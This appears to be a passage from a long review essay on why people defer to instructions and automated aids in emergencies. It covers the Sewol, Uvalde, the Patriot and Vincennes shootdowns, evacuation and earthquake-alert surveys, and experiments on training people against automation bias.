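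South Korea's maritime safety tribunal reported on the sinking of the Sewol in April 2025. The Maritime Executive's *Safety Panel Rules That Sewol Sinking Started With a Steering Failure* (2025) explains that the tribunal concluded a steering failure had started the capsize and the cargo had then shifted. The ship was carrying about twice its permitted cargo. According to The Asia Business Daily, the tribunal attributed the large number of deaths to the crew's failure to take active rescue measures. This finding concerns bad command by the people who gave the instruction and then left, rather than deference by the passengers who followed it. The Supreme Court had taken a similar view when it upheld the captain's life sentence, saying that he "could have easily informed the passengers" of the danger, as quoted in The Korea Herald's *Top court upholds life sentence against Sewol captain*.

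Monash University's account places the disaster in a Confucian culture with strict ideas about the duties of seniors. Culture may have mattered, but office workers in New York also went back upstairs because a guard told them to. Without a comparison to passengers from another culture who heard the same announcement, the sinking can't show how much culture mattered.

The Diplomat (2024) reports that most of the survivors had ignored the announcement. Even if true, this does not show how much ignoring it helped, because some people who left their cabins may also have died. Suppose 100 of the 172 survivors had left early. If 110 people left early in total, 91% of them survived, compared with 20% of everyone else. If 250 left early, the survival rates are 40% and 32%. Divers found victims inside the ship wearing life vests, which suggests leaving early helped a great deal, although some of those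 victims may have tried to leave too late.

### Officers who waited at Uvalde

On 24 May 2022, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas. American School & University's *Uvalde Review* (2024) reports that the gunman was killed 77 minutes after the first police officers arrived. According to VOA, officers waited in a hallway for more than an hour while pupils made emergency calls, until a tactical team led by the US Border Patrol burst into the classroom.

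In 2024, the US Justice Department published a review of the police response to the Uvalde school shooting. AllSides' *Uvalde shooting report sharply critical of police response, leaders* (2024) quotes its main conclusion that officers should have recognised an active shooter immediately and kept moving towards the classrooms until they got in. The reviewers judged that the officers had enough people and equipment to do so. Police officials also "demonstrated no urgency" in setting up a command post, according to Associated Press' *Justice Department report finds ‘cascading failures’ and ‘no urgency’* (2024).

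These two failures need different remedies. Police normally confront an active shooter immediately, but may contain a lone barricaded suspect and wait for specialists. An officer who mistook the gunman for a barricaded suspect was following the wrong plan, and a commander who made the same mistake would have told everyone to keep waiting. An officer who recognised an active shooter but waited for an order might have been helped by a clear leader or clear permission to act without one. A third officer in the same corridor could simply have been afraid to face the gunman's rifle, and might have needed something else.

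The reviewers said the most significant failure was that officers did not treat the gunman as an active shooter and push forward, so the lack of a leader was probably not the whole problem. They also criticised communication, technology, policy and training. Campus Safety's *DOJ* (2024) adds poor security at the school and a lack of preparation. Poor communication could itself have made officers wait, because an officer who thought the gunman was alone had much more reason to hold back than one who knew that children were calling from the classroom.

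The volunteer's dilemma may have made things worse. *‘Cascade of Failures’ in Response to Uvalde School Shooting, Investigation Finds* (Blad, 2024) describes a massive response by several agencies. Each officer could therefore hope that somebody else would go first, and whoever did might die. In the simple model of this dilemma, if the personal loss from acting is 90% of the benefit, there is an 89% chance that none of ten people will act, compared with 21% when the loss is a quarter of the benefit. To find out whether this happened at Uvalde, an investigator would have to ask the officers whom they had expected to go in.

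Time pressure is a poor explanation for most of the delay. The officers had little time at first, but over the next hour they could have asked who was in charge or agreed on a leader. Blad reports that Attorney General Merrick Garland said a quicker response would have meant fewer deaths, which shows how harmful the delay was but doesn't explain why the officers waited.

### Air-defence crews who trusted or rejected the machine

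During the Iraq War in 2003, the US Army's Patriot missile system misidentified two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, and its missiles killed three aircrew. Jovchevski and colleagues report that the operators followed the system's classification even though they had noticed some of its displays were wrong.

Under the definition used by Jovchevski and colleagues, this was automation bias only if the operators had a reasonable chance to check. Knowing that a system makes mistakes is a reason for caution, but it isn't enough to tell whether a particular target is a friendly aircraft or a missile. If an enemy missile would kill ten soldiers at the battery and a mistaken launch would kill two aircrew, firing would save lives on average when the chance of a real missile was above one in six. An operator could therefore distrust the system quite a lot and still reasonably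 fire. But if friendly aircraft greatly outnumbered enemy missiles, the chance may have been well below one in six even after the warning, in which case the operators should have held their fire.

In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own wrong judgement. The paper uses the case to show that algorithm aversion can be as harmful as automation bias.

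Whether this was algorithm aversion depends on what the crew saw. If the system labelled the aircraft as an airliner, the crew overrode a correct identification. If it only showed the correct height, course and radio signals, someone could have misread them without rejecting any advice. A clearer display might prevent a misreading, but it would help less if the crew had already made up its mind.

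The two cases contradict the claim that people under threat do whatever the machine recommends. In both, the crew fired at aircraft that were not attacking them. People who expect an attack may accept a machine's output when it confirms the threat and reject it when it does not. This explains both cases more neatly than a general tendency to trust or distrust machines, but two cases are not enough to establish it. A fair test would also need to include crews who correctly held their fire.

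Airline pilots have overridden correct warnings too. In two of the accidents the NTSB reviewed, the captain continued the approach after an alarm warned that the aircraft was dangerously close to the ground or descending too fast. In one of them, the flight engineer switched the alarm off, and the first officer did not challenge the captain for descending too low. One person can therefore trust a machine too little while a colleague defers to that person too much.

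### Missing cases and hindsight

The NTSB started with 293 airline accidents, 75 of which had received a major investigation, and kept the 37 in which it had cited the crew's actions as a cause or contributing factor. The figure of 31 out of 37 therefore doesn't show how often pilots fail to monitor or challenge each other across all flights, since they may also fail to do so on many flights that land safely. The NTSB acknowledged that it could not compare successful crews with unsuccessful ones, and that pilots often make errors on routine flights without having an accident. To measure how much a failure to challenge errors adds to the danger, observers would have to count unchallenged errors on ordinary flights.

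Even when investigators can show that someone followed wrong advice, that person might have made the same mistake without it. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues in which an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots with this checklist, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those with a traditional one. This suggests that about a third of the pilots who made the error with the automated checklist would probably have made it anyway. An investigator with one wrecked aircraft and no comparison group would find it hard to tell whether its pilots would have made the same error without the advice.

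Inquiries also leave out most of the occasions when deference saves lives. Suppose that following official instructions saves ten people in each of 95 fires and kills 30 in each of another five. The instructions save 950 people and kill 150, but the public inquiries will be about the five fires. Someone who read only those reports could conclude that people should ignore official instructions.

The 9/11 Commission acknowledged that hindsight makes wrong guidance look more obviously wrong than it did at the time. Before the second plane hit, there were good reasons to stay in the South Tower. There were hazards outside, many people had been injured while evacuating after the 1993 bombing of the complex, and nobody seems to have imagined another plane. The Commission found it less understandable that guards sent people back up from the lobby, since the guards could have kept them there or perhaps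 sent them out through the underground concourse. That criticism does not depend on hindsight, since the fire chiefs did not foresee the second plane either but still decided to evacuate the South Tower because of the damage to the North Tower.

The same test applies to the Uvalde reviewers' conclusion. Whether an officer should have recognised an active shooter depends on what that officer had seen and heard by then, not on how many people were later found dead.

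Witnesses' accounts to investigators may also be unreliable, because witnesses can face prosecution, as the Sewol's crew and the coast guard officials did. Somebody who did nothing may be telling the truth when they say they were waiting for orders, but that explanation is also useful as a defence.

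## Surveys and video of how people respond

Survivors of real emergencies often say they delayed before acting, but they seem to have spent much of that time finding out what was happening. Many people also fail to act on correct automated warnings, which is not what one would expect from experiments on automation bias.

### Six minutes in the World Trade Center

Gershon, Magda and colleagues (2011), in *The World Trade Center evacuation study*, surveyed 1,444 people who had left the towers on 11 September 2001. On average, they started to leave about six minutes after the first plane hit, and about five of those minutes passed before they decided to go. The slowest started after 44 minutes. Averill, Mileti and colleagues (2005), in *Occupant Behavior, Egress, and Emergency Communications*, describe a separate NIST survey that included 803 telephone interviews. Its averages were similar,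 between 4.2 and 7.4 minutes depending on the tower and floor.

Disaster researchers call the search for information and confirmation "milling". The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) lists milling, finding family or friends, and getting ready to go as things that delay protective action after a warning.

Gershon and colleagues asked what people did after deciding to leave but before setting off. About 40% gathered their belongings, 33% looked for friends or colleagues and 18% made phone calls. Only 7% waited for directions, and 1% tried to get permission.

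The question covered only about the last minute of the delay, so these figures contradict the idea that people in danger wait for orders less than they seem to. It missed anyone who sat at a desk for five minutes because nobody had told them to go. Half of the evacuees said they had left partly because someone told them to, and half had not felt confident about getting out without directions from fire or security staff. Some of those told to leave might have stayed much longer if nobody had spoken to them, while others may have taken "get out" as news of the danger rather than an order.

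The two surveys differ on how a sense of danger affected the delay. Gershon and colleagues found that people who thought the situation serious from the start had nearly four times the odds of leaving early. But Kuligowski and Mileti (2009), in *Modeling Pre-Evacuation Delay by Occupants in World Trade Center Towers*, analysed NIST's telephone interviews and found that people who saw the event as more serious delayed longer. Smoke and damage may have alarmed people and also led them to look for information, which takes time. It could also be that people who stayed longer came to see the event as more serious because they had more time to discover how bad things were.

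For most of the survivors, the delay did little harm. Forty of the 1,444 got out in the last ten minutes before their tower collapsed, so if everyone had taken ten minutes longer, about 3% would still have been inside. But a survey of survivors can't include anyone the delay killed, and people high in the South Tower had only 16 minutes before the second plane hit.

Leaving out the people who died probably distorts the 7% figure less than the narrow question does. Gershon and colleagues estimate that 87% of the towers' occupants got out. Even if everyone else had waited for directions, the share who waited would rise only to about 19%, and many of those who died had no way out. Memory is another problem, because people filled in the questionnaire about two years after the attacks. It included a timeline to help them remember, which may have biased their answers towards the times printed on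 it.

More detailed messages may shorten milling. Wood, Mileti and colleagues (2017) tested phone alerts containing different amounts of information in *Milling and Public Warnings*, and found that longer ones made people less inclined to look for confirmation. These were reactions to test messages, and people may behave differently in a fire. Still, a tunnel operator who wants drivers to abandon their cars should probably tell them where the fire is and which exit to use, rather than just "evacuate".

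### Earthquake alerts in Japan

An earthquake sends out fast, weak waves ahead of the slower ones that do most of the damage. Warning systems detect the fast waves and send an automatic alert, which may arrive only seconds before strong shaking, leaving people hardly any time to seek confirmation before acting.

Doshisha University's *Improving the Effectiveness of Earthquake Early Warning Systems* (2024) describes two surveys by Kazuya Nakayachi and colleagues in which few people protected themselves immediately after receiving an alert on their phones. Of 3,000 people surveyed after an earthquake in Chiba in 2021, about 34% first turned their attention to the phone and 36% stayed still and waited for the shaking. Another 7% protected themselves at once, and 10% did so as their second response. Of the 829 who began by checking the screen, 51 (6%) protected themselves next. After an earthquake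 in Ishikawa in 2023, 46% of 1,000 people turned to their phones first, and fewer than 10% protected themselves immediately.

People may stay still even when they believe an alert. *Residents' Reactions to Earthquake Early Warnings in Japan* (2019) reports earlier surveys of 299 and 450 people, in which most residents stayed still because they were bracing themselves mentally, and they valued the warning for giving them time to do so. They had accepted the machine's judgement that shaking was coming, so they were not refusing to defer to it. They were waiting for the earthquake rather than for instructions.

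Ohtomo, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Disaster Literacy Factors on People’s Reaction*, report a much higher rate of action. Of 491 people across Japan who had received an alert, 35% reported a physical response, 52% reported only motionless responses, such as looking for information, and 13% reported no action. But the question asked what people had done or *had been about to do*, so some of the 35% may only have meant to act. Respondents could also tick several answers, so the 35% would include somebody who read the screen for ten seconds and then ducked.

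People who had made more preparations at home were more likely to act, as were those who expected a major earthquake or whose families had been through a disaster. Having seen an official map of local earthquake hazards made no detectable difference. Ohtomo and colleagues suggest that vividly imagining the damage prompts people to act, while knowing about a map does not. The link with preparation may exist because cautious people tend both to secure their furniture and to duck when an alert sounds. If so, persuading other people to secure their furniture might not make them more likely to duck.

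### Weak shaking and strong alerts

Google began sending earthquake alerts to Android phones in New Zealand in 2021 with almost no public explanation. *Knowledge, perceptions, and behavioral responses to earthquake early warning* (2023) describes surveys after two earthquakes that October. About 2,000 of the 3,150 respondents had received an alert. Few protected themselves. People more often looked for information, told others, prepared themselves mentally, or stopped and waited.

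In an earlier survey of more than 3,000 New Zealanders, 81% said they would drop, cover and hold on if they got a warning, according to the Natural Hazards Commission's *New Zealanders keen for an earthquake early warning system*. People may be as bad at predicting their response to an alert as nurses were at predicting whether they would obey a doctor's wrong order, but the survey asked about a warning of significant shaking. In the two real earthquakes, about 87% and 79% of those who felt anything described the shaking as weak or light, and most people probably received the milder of Google's two alerts, which appears as an ordinary notification. Many who did nothing said they had expected light shaking, and they were mostly right.

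Some also said they hadn't had enough time, and up to a fifth of people got the alert after the shaking had started. It would be unfair to say these people ignored a warning.

Google's own figures look much better. In *Android Earthquake Alerts*, Stogaitis (2025) reports that more than 1.5 million people answered a survey that accompanied both the weaker and stronger alerts. "Drop, Cover, and Hold On" was the most common response to the stronger alert, which takes over the screen, makes a loud noise and tells people what to do.

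The most common response was not necessarily a majority response, however, and many of the people who responded that way may have been reacting to the earthquake itself. According to Physics World, 36% of respondents got the alert before the shaking, 28% during it and 23% afterwards. Someone who dives under a table while the room is moving might have done so without an alert. The only way to tell whether the alert made a difference is to compare people who got a warning with similar people who didn't. The New Zealand paper cites a comparison from Mexico, by Vaiciulyte and colleagues, which found little difference between the two groups' reactions.

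The survey was also voluntary, and people who had taken cover may have been more willing to answer it than people who had gone back to sleep. The enormous sample doesn't correct for this. If 20% of recipients took cover and were three times as likely to respond as the rest, about 43% of responses would come from people who took cover, at any sample size.

In a later study of one earthquake off Turkey in 2025, *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts*, Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that recipients were highly likely to protect themselves or warn others, consistent with Google's larger survey. The system alerted more than 16 million people, with a median of 56 seconds before weak shaking began. Most Japanese and New Zealand recipients probably had much less time, which may explain part of the difference in response. The instruction on the screen may also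 explain some of it. Nakayachi and colleagues recommend adding words such as "protect yourself now" to Japanese alerts.

### The false missile alert in Hawaii

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a warning of an incoming ballistic missile, telling people to seek immediate shelter and adding, "This is not a drill." An employee of the state's emergency agency had sent it after mistaking a drill for a real attack, and the correction reached phones 38 minutes later. The agency did not require a second person to approve the alert, and its plans for the exercise included no procedure for sending an all-clear, as Murthy, Krishna and colleagues (2019) explain in *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions*.

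Sarah DeYoung and colleagues surveyed residents afterwards and found that most had not sheltered immediately. The University of Georgia's *Don’t panic* reports that they had looked for more information instead, mainly from major news outlets and social media. The team recruited volunteers through social media and email, so the survey probably overcounts people who would check social media in an emergency.

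Some people acted without hesitating. MPR News' *Missile alert mistake feeds doubts about real emergency* (2018) describes families huddled in bathtubs, students running for cover, and drivers who left their cars on a highway to shelter in a tunnel. Others decided they could do nothing and waited for the attack. More than 5,000 calls overwhelmed the emergency line on Oahu.

Looking for confirmation helped some people. Government Technology's *Researchers to Use Hawaii Missile Alert Scare to Survey Social Media Trust* reports that a member of Congress tweeted the first public denial at 8:19 and the agency issued its own a minute later. Someone watching Twitter could have known the truth about 25 minutes before the correction reached phones. But a missile from North Korea would take only about 20 minutes to reach Hawaii. If the attack had been real, someone who searched for 12 minutes before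 looking for shelter would have had very little time left.

Anyone in a windowless room with a phone signal could shelter and search at the same time, so a survey that records only a person's first action will miss those who did both. Some people may also have searched because they didn't know how to obey the alert. Murthy and colleagues analysed 14,530 tweets and found people asking what kind of shelter could protect them from a missile. They selected tweets by keyword rather than location, so some of the people tweeting may not have been in Hawaii. A more credible alert would have made no difference to people who already believed the alert but did not know where to go.

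The response to the alert shows that an official phone message with an explicit order and a threat of imminent death may not be enough to make most people act at once. The alert came from a mistaken employee rather than an automated detector, so the response isn't evidence of how much people trust a machine's judgement.

### Leaders nobody appointed

Among the World Trade Center evacuees, 32% told Gershon and colleagues that they had left in a crowd directed by someone who had taken charge. They described these leaders as calm, knowledgeable and authoritative. Many people followed a leader nobody had appointed, which counts against the claim that people wait for an official leader, but not against the claim that they like to have a leader.

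Evacuees with such a leader had about 1.5 times the others' odds of starting late, so if half of the others started late, about 60% of those with a leader did. People who followed a group had similarly raised odds. Gathering a group takes time, which may explain the delay. But leaders may also have collected people who were slow to move anyway, so this does not show that anyone would have left sooner alone. Members of the official fire safety teams also started later, probably because they were helping others get out.

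Strangers in emergencies often seem to cooperate even without a leader. In *Everyone for Themselves?* (2009), John Drury, Chris Cocking and Stephen Reicher interviewed 21 survivors of 11 mass emergencies. They argue that shared danger can give a crowd a shared identity, which leads people to help each other and behave in an orderly way. Survivors who had felt more united with the crowd described more of this behavior. With so few interviews, it is hard to tell whether feeling united led people to help or receiving help made them feel united. Survivors may also prefer to remember acts of kindness, and the study could not include anyone who was left behind and died.

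Evidence of solidarity undermines a common reason for withholding information in an emergency, the fear that a crowd will panic if it knows the truth. It does not show that people leave promptly, because helping others can slow them down.

Leadership can also shift within an organisation that already has a chain of command. Nesse (2016), in *When Leadership Matters More Than Leaders*, studied the Norwegian energy company Statoil during its response to a terrorist attack and siege at a plant abroad in 2013. Authority moved between people and teams according to who had the competence and legitimacy to deal with each problem, and leaders stepped outside their formal roles. If authority became centralised in a crisis, we would expect the opposite. Nesse collected the data during the crisis, so they depend less on memory than the survivors' accounts do. But the study covers only one company, which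 had trained crisis staff and a siege to manage. A tunnel crew with a minute to act has much less opportunity to shift authority between people.

### Bystanders on camera

Video does not depend on people's memories. In *Would I Be Helped?* (2020), Richard Philpot and colleagues examined surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. In about nine out of ten, at least one bystander did something to help, and usually several did. Somebody was more likely to step in when more bystanders were present.

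This is compatible with the laboratory finding that each person is less likely to help when others are present. If five bystanders each had a 36% chance of helping and acted independently, the chance that at least one would help would be 89%. In Campos-Mercade's laboratory game, victims also did better in larger groups. The footage is harder to reconcile with students sitting still in a room full of smoke, but a street fight is much easier to recognise as an emergency than smoke from a vent.

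Philpot and colleagues found that someone helped in nine out of ten conflicts, but they counted calming gestures and comforting a victim as help, as well as pulling an attacker away, so the help did not necessarily make the victim safe. Cameras mostly cover busy public places, so they miss conflicts in homes and on empty streets, where a victim may have one potential helper or none. A silent recording also can't show whether a bystander acted unprompted or because a friend said "do something", a distinction central to a study of waiting.

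### Why alerts persuade fewer people than laboratory advisers

People deferred to the random robot in 58% of disagreements in the drone experiment, and nearly everyone followed Wagner's evacuation robots. Yet only 7% of the Chiba respondents protected themselves as soon as their phones warned them. Part of this gap arises because participants in the drone experiment only had to change an answer, whereas the Chiba respondents had to get under a table. Many of those who stayed still would presumably have said yes if asked whether they expected shaking.

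The effort of obeying an alert also matters. Crawling under a desk in an office is awkward, and embarrassing if nothing happens. The effort theory predicts that people will ignore alarms that take a lot of effort to obey, and the alert surveys fit this prediction better than most experiments do.

Experience may reinforce the habit of ignoring alerts, because people who ignore them mostly come to no harm. Operators in Parasuraman and Manzey's model learn to stop checking in much the same way. Some New Zealanders said they did nothing because they had been all right in earlier earthquakes. Learning this way would make people rely too much on an aid that is usually right and too little on a correct warning about something that is usually mild.

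Laboratory experiments also tend to remove other sources of advice, such as the news, neighbours and Twitter, which residents of Hawaii could consult. In Nayyar and Wagner's online evacuations, far fewer people followed the robot when they could see a crowd going the other way. Experiments in which the machine is the only adviser may therefore exaggerate how far people would defer to it in a street or an office.

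This evidence doesn't settle whether people are more likely to obey an alert when they are rushed. Comparing people who had five seconds of warning with people who had fifty would be misleading, because those with fifty seconds are usually further from the earthquake and feel weaker shaking, which gives them less reason to take cover. A fair comparison would need people who expected equally strong shaking but had different amounts of time. A drill that randomly varied the warning time could provide that more easily than an earthquake.

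## Training people to check the machine

In several experiments, people followed a machine's wrong advice less often after training or a warning. The improvement was usually partial, and people tended to become careful only about the kind of failure they had already seen. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in 2010 that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. They are right if they meant that neither eliminates it, but both can reduce it.

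### Explaining the errors

The second experiment in Skitka's report to NASA used the same flight task as the first, with a joystick, gauges and a fallible aid. Of the 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 in pairs. Over four simulated flights, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students again knew that it could make both kinds of error.

The training came in three versions. One told students that they could check the aid's instructions, and another told them that they must. The third explained omission and commission errors, said that people with automated aids tend to make them, and told students to check every instruction. For half the students, the word "Verify" appeared on the screen with each instruction.

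| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
| --- | --- |
| Students could check | 3.84 |
| Students must check | 3.31 |
| Errors explained, and students must check | 2.59 |

Training that explained the errors cut commission errors by about a third compared with ordinary training. Neither the order to check nor the "Verify" prompt had a significant effect by itself. The prompt appeared with both right and wrong instructions, so it didn't help students decide which ones to doubt.

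It is less certain that explaining the errors works better than ordering people to check. Skitka reports a significant difference between those two groups, but the test statistic (12.8) is more than three times the value calculated from the averages and standard deviations (about 3.8). Based on the standard deviations, a gap of 0.72 errors between groups of this size would arise by chance about one time in seven. The larger gap between the first and third groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

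Omission errors averaged 1.85 out of six, regardless of training. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report the same contrast in their journal article on the experiment. A likely reason is that a wrong instruction gives people something to check, whereas an aid that fails to alert them gives them no cue. To catch its omissions, they have to keep watching the gauges while doing everything else.

A second person did not help either. The students missed about 31% of the unannounced events. If two people had watched independently, each with that miss rate, both would have missed only about 10% of the events, or 0.6 out of six. But the co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, and each member of a pair could assume that the other was watching the gauges. A tunnel control room with two busy operators may likewise be less safe than it looks.

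Skitka did not report whether the training also made students reject correct instructions, which matters more when the machine is right more often. Suppose a tunnel's fire panel gives five wrong recommendations in every 1,000, and training cuts the share of these that operators follow from 64% to 43%, as explaining the errors did here. The training then prevents about one mistake per 1,000 recommendations. If it also makes operators reject an extra 1% of the 995 correct recommendations, it causes about ten mistakes.

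### Letting the machine fail in practice

Failure-exposure training goes further than explaining a machine's errors, because trainees experience the errors themselves. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested it in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), using a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The operator could check the aid by clicking to reveal tank levels, gas flows and graphs, each of which disappeared after ten seconds. Two small side tasks competed for the operator's attention.

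The analysis covered 23 engineering students. They first spent a four-hour session learning to find and manage faults by hand, so they had the skill to catch the aid's mistakes. On another day, the researchers introduced the aid, warned all the students that it might fail and told them to cross-check it. The aid then handled ten practice faults perfectly for about half of the students. For the others, it gave no alarm for two of the ten, and the experimenter gave feedback to make sure they knew about the missed faults.

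The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, gave no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| Aid's failure | Students who had only heard of failures | Students who had met missed alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First missed alarm | 80% overlooked the fault | 18.2% overlooked it |
| Second missed alarm | 22.2% overlooked the fault | 18.2% overlooked it |

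At the first missed alarm, these percentages represent about eight of 10 people and two of 11. With groups this small, the true size of the effect is uncertain, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The students who had experienced missed alarms also looked up more information while the aid was silent, at about 19 clicks a minute compared with 14.

By the second missed alarm the gap had disappeared, because the other students had learned much the same lesson from the first. The training therefore mainly protected people against the first failure. The value of that protection depends on how dangerous the failure is, and would be great if the system missed a fire with forty cars in the tunnel.

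The training made almost no difference to how many students followed the false diagnosis. Overall, 74% did, including students who had learned not to rely on the aid's silence.

Manzey, Bahner and Hüper had tried the reverse in 2006 by having the aid give false diagnoses during training. According to Bahner and colleagues, people who had seen these false diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but an exploratory analysis found that they looked up no more information while it was silent. The same three researchers published a journal article in 2008, possibly about the same participants. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21% of the people in that work followed a false diagnosis, and that people who had never seen the aid fail relied on it more without checking. The 21% is much lower than 74%,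 but the two figures come from different experiments, and training may not be the only reason they differ.

People in these experiments learned to distrust the function that had failed and went on trusting the other one. This fits Meyer's distinction between complying with an alarm and relying on its silence. It can be sensible, since a broken smoke detector is only weak evidence that the software choosing the fan direction is faulty too. But trainers therefore have to stage every kind of failure they want people to catch. A tunnel operator who has practised only with fires that the panel missed might watch the cameras more closely and still blow the smoke the wrong way when the panel indicates the wrong end.

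A failure during the work itself can have a similar effect. In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey warned 88 engineering students always to cross-check the aid, then gave them a later version of the same task. For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis was false. It then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses before a final false one. Only 4.5% of those who had seen the early failure followed the final false diagnosis, compared with 20.4% of the others.

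The published counts for each group suggest that the benefit may have faded:

| Correct diagnoses before the final false one | Followed it, no early failure | Followed it, after an early failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5, over about 30 minutes | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20, over about two hours | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Reichenbach and colleagues conclude that the effect on behaviour lasted. They base this on the two-hour session, where students who had seen an early failure kept looking up more of the necessary readings (97.4% compared with 92.0%), even while their trust in the aid recovered. The extra checking took no measurable extra time. But nearly all of the reduction in errors came from the students tested after half an hour, and the counts are too small to show whether the benefit shrank or survived for two hours.

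### Looking without seeing

Training that makes people check more will not help if they don't take in what they find. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, about a fifth of the students who followed the false diagnosis had looked up every reading they needed to refute it. In the first of the two experiments by Manzey and colleagues, 11 of the 18 who followed the false diagnosis had done so.

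The time students spent on each reading suggests that those who missed the false diagnosis went on with the checks they had learned without paying attention to the results. They spent no longer on readings that contradicted the diagnosis than on ordinary ones, while students who caught the error spent much longer than usual on the contradictory readings.

Reichenbach and colleagues tested this explanation by stopping the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the final false diagnosis, and asking what the student had seen. Of the eleven students who accepted it, six had not completed the necessary checks. The other five had, but four of those could not correctly report what the readings showed. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. This resembles the airline pilots' false memories of an engine fire, except that the researchers questioned the students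 immediately.

Only one of the 11 students followed the aid despite knowing that the readings contradicted it, and that student could not give a clear reason for the decision. This is the only clear case of what Jovchevski and colleagues call strong automation bias. For the other ten, the problem was attention, as Parasuraman and Manzey's model predicts.

These results may help explain why ordering students to check had so little effect in Skitka's experiment. A person can obey such an order by glancing at the right gauge. If operators had to say what the cameras show before accepting the panel's recommendation, they would find it harder to comply without looking properly. But this would take time, and these experiments did not test it.

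### Warnings about AI errors

A warning is much cheaper than a simulator session. Everyone in the spacecraft experiments received a warning, so those experiments show only what experience adds to it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) compared people who received a warning with people who did not.

Participants looked at pictures of tissue samples and decided whether each patient had an invented disease, based on whether most of the cells were dark or light. A simulated AI recommended an answer for each sample. It was right on 50 of the 60 samples and wrong on the other ten, which all had the same mixture of cells.

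In the first experiment, with 175 students, Vicente and Matute told one group that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told another that 80% were correct, and gave a third no figure. On the ten misleading samples, the groups' error rates were 13%, 20% and 29%, respectively. The only significant difference was between the first and third groups, in the second half of the samples. Vicente and Matute recommend stressing the AI's risk of error instead of its accuracy, but the difference between 13% and 20% could be due to chance.

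The next two experiments used a general warning that AI systems can make mistakes and be biased. In one, with 198 participants, the warning cut errors on the misleading samples from about 30% to 17%. In the other, with 243 participants, the error rates were 35% without the warning and 32% with it, and the difference was not significant. Both results are compatible with a modest benefit. An average that gives more weight to the more precise result shows a reduction of about nine percentage points.

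In the last experiment, a group that worked without the AI got only 4% of the same samples wrong. Even people who had read the warning made about eight times as many errors on these samples.

Some of the harm continued after the AI was gone. When participants classified more samples of the misleading kind by themselves, those who had used the AI without a warning got 24% wrong, compared with 15% for those who had used it with a warning and 6% for those who had never used it. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced this after-effect, since only the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never used the AI. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the evidence for a reduction is weak.

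In the first experiment, information about the AI's errors did not make people worse on the samples that the AI got right. That is reassuring, but the task was so easy that people hardly needed the AI's advice. An operator who cannot see through the smoke may depend on the panel, and could do much worse by doubting it when it is right.

### Making people responsible

If people defer to a machine partly to hand over responsibility, making them responsible again should reduce their deference. The evidence for this is mixed. In a flight-simulation experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), people who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions checked the automation more and showed less automation bias. But in *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on airline pilots had no significant effect.

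*Check the box! How to deal with automation bias* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) compared giving people responsibility with giving them a warning in personnel selection. The 93 participants, mostly psychology students, chose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, using a dashboard that rated the applicants. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one whose academic title it did not recognise. Participants could discover these errors only by opening the more detailed pages.

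One group read a warning that similar systems make errors and an instruction to check all the relevant information. Another read that European data-protection law made them responsible for the decision, and that they had to verify the dashboard's ratings and explain their choices afterwards. A control group read only how the dashboard worked. The warning about errors increased checking, but the message about responsibility did not.

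People who read the message about responsibility reported feeling more responsible than the control group did (3.5 compared with 2.6 on a five-point scale), but they didn't check more. Both messages told people to verify the ratings, so the reason given seems to have mattered. Someone who hears that a system makes mistakes has grounds to expect that checking will find some, while hearing about a legal duty may make checking seem like a formality.

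The effect of accountability may also depend on what people are accountable for. The students in the 2000 experiment were accountable for their accuracy or their overall performance, and checking the gauges directly improved both. Kupfer and colleagues' participants expected to explain their reasons, and someone can give a reasonable explanation for choosing an applicant without noticing that the rating was wrong. Airline pilots are already accountable for their flights, so hearing it from an experimenter may make no difference.

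People who opened more of the detailed pages chose more suitable applicants in both tasks. Participants who had read about errors also rated their own decisions more highly. But more checking and higher confidence do not show that the warning improved people's choices. Vicente and Matute list this experiment among those where it is unclear whether telling people about errors protected their decisions.

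### Cadets and civilians

A survey experiment by Kahn and colleagues compared people with military training to people without it. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, had seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shapes of its wings and tail. In most rounds, they then received advice that the researchers said came from an AI or a human analyst, and they could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn had run the same experiment in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries and published the results in 2024. The comparison group was the 702 of those adults who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

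On the easier rounds with AI advice, where people could see enough to work out the right answer, civilians followed wrong advice in 9.0% of the rounds analysed and cadets in 3.9%. The advice was wrong in only about half of those rounds, so civilians followed roughly 18% of the wrong recommendations and cadets roughly 8%. The figures were similar (18.2% and 8.3%) after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI.

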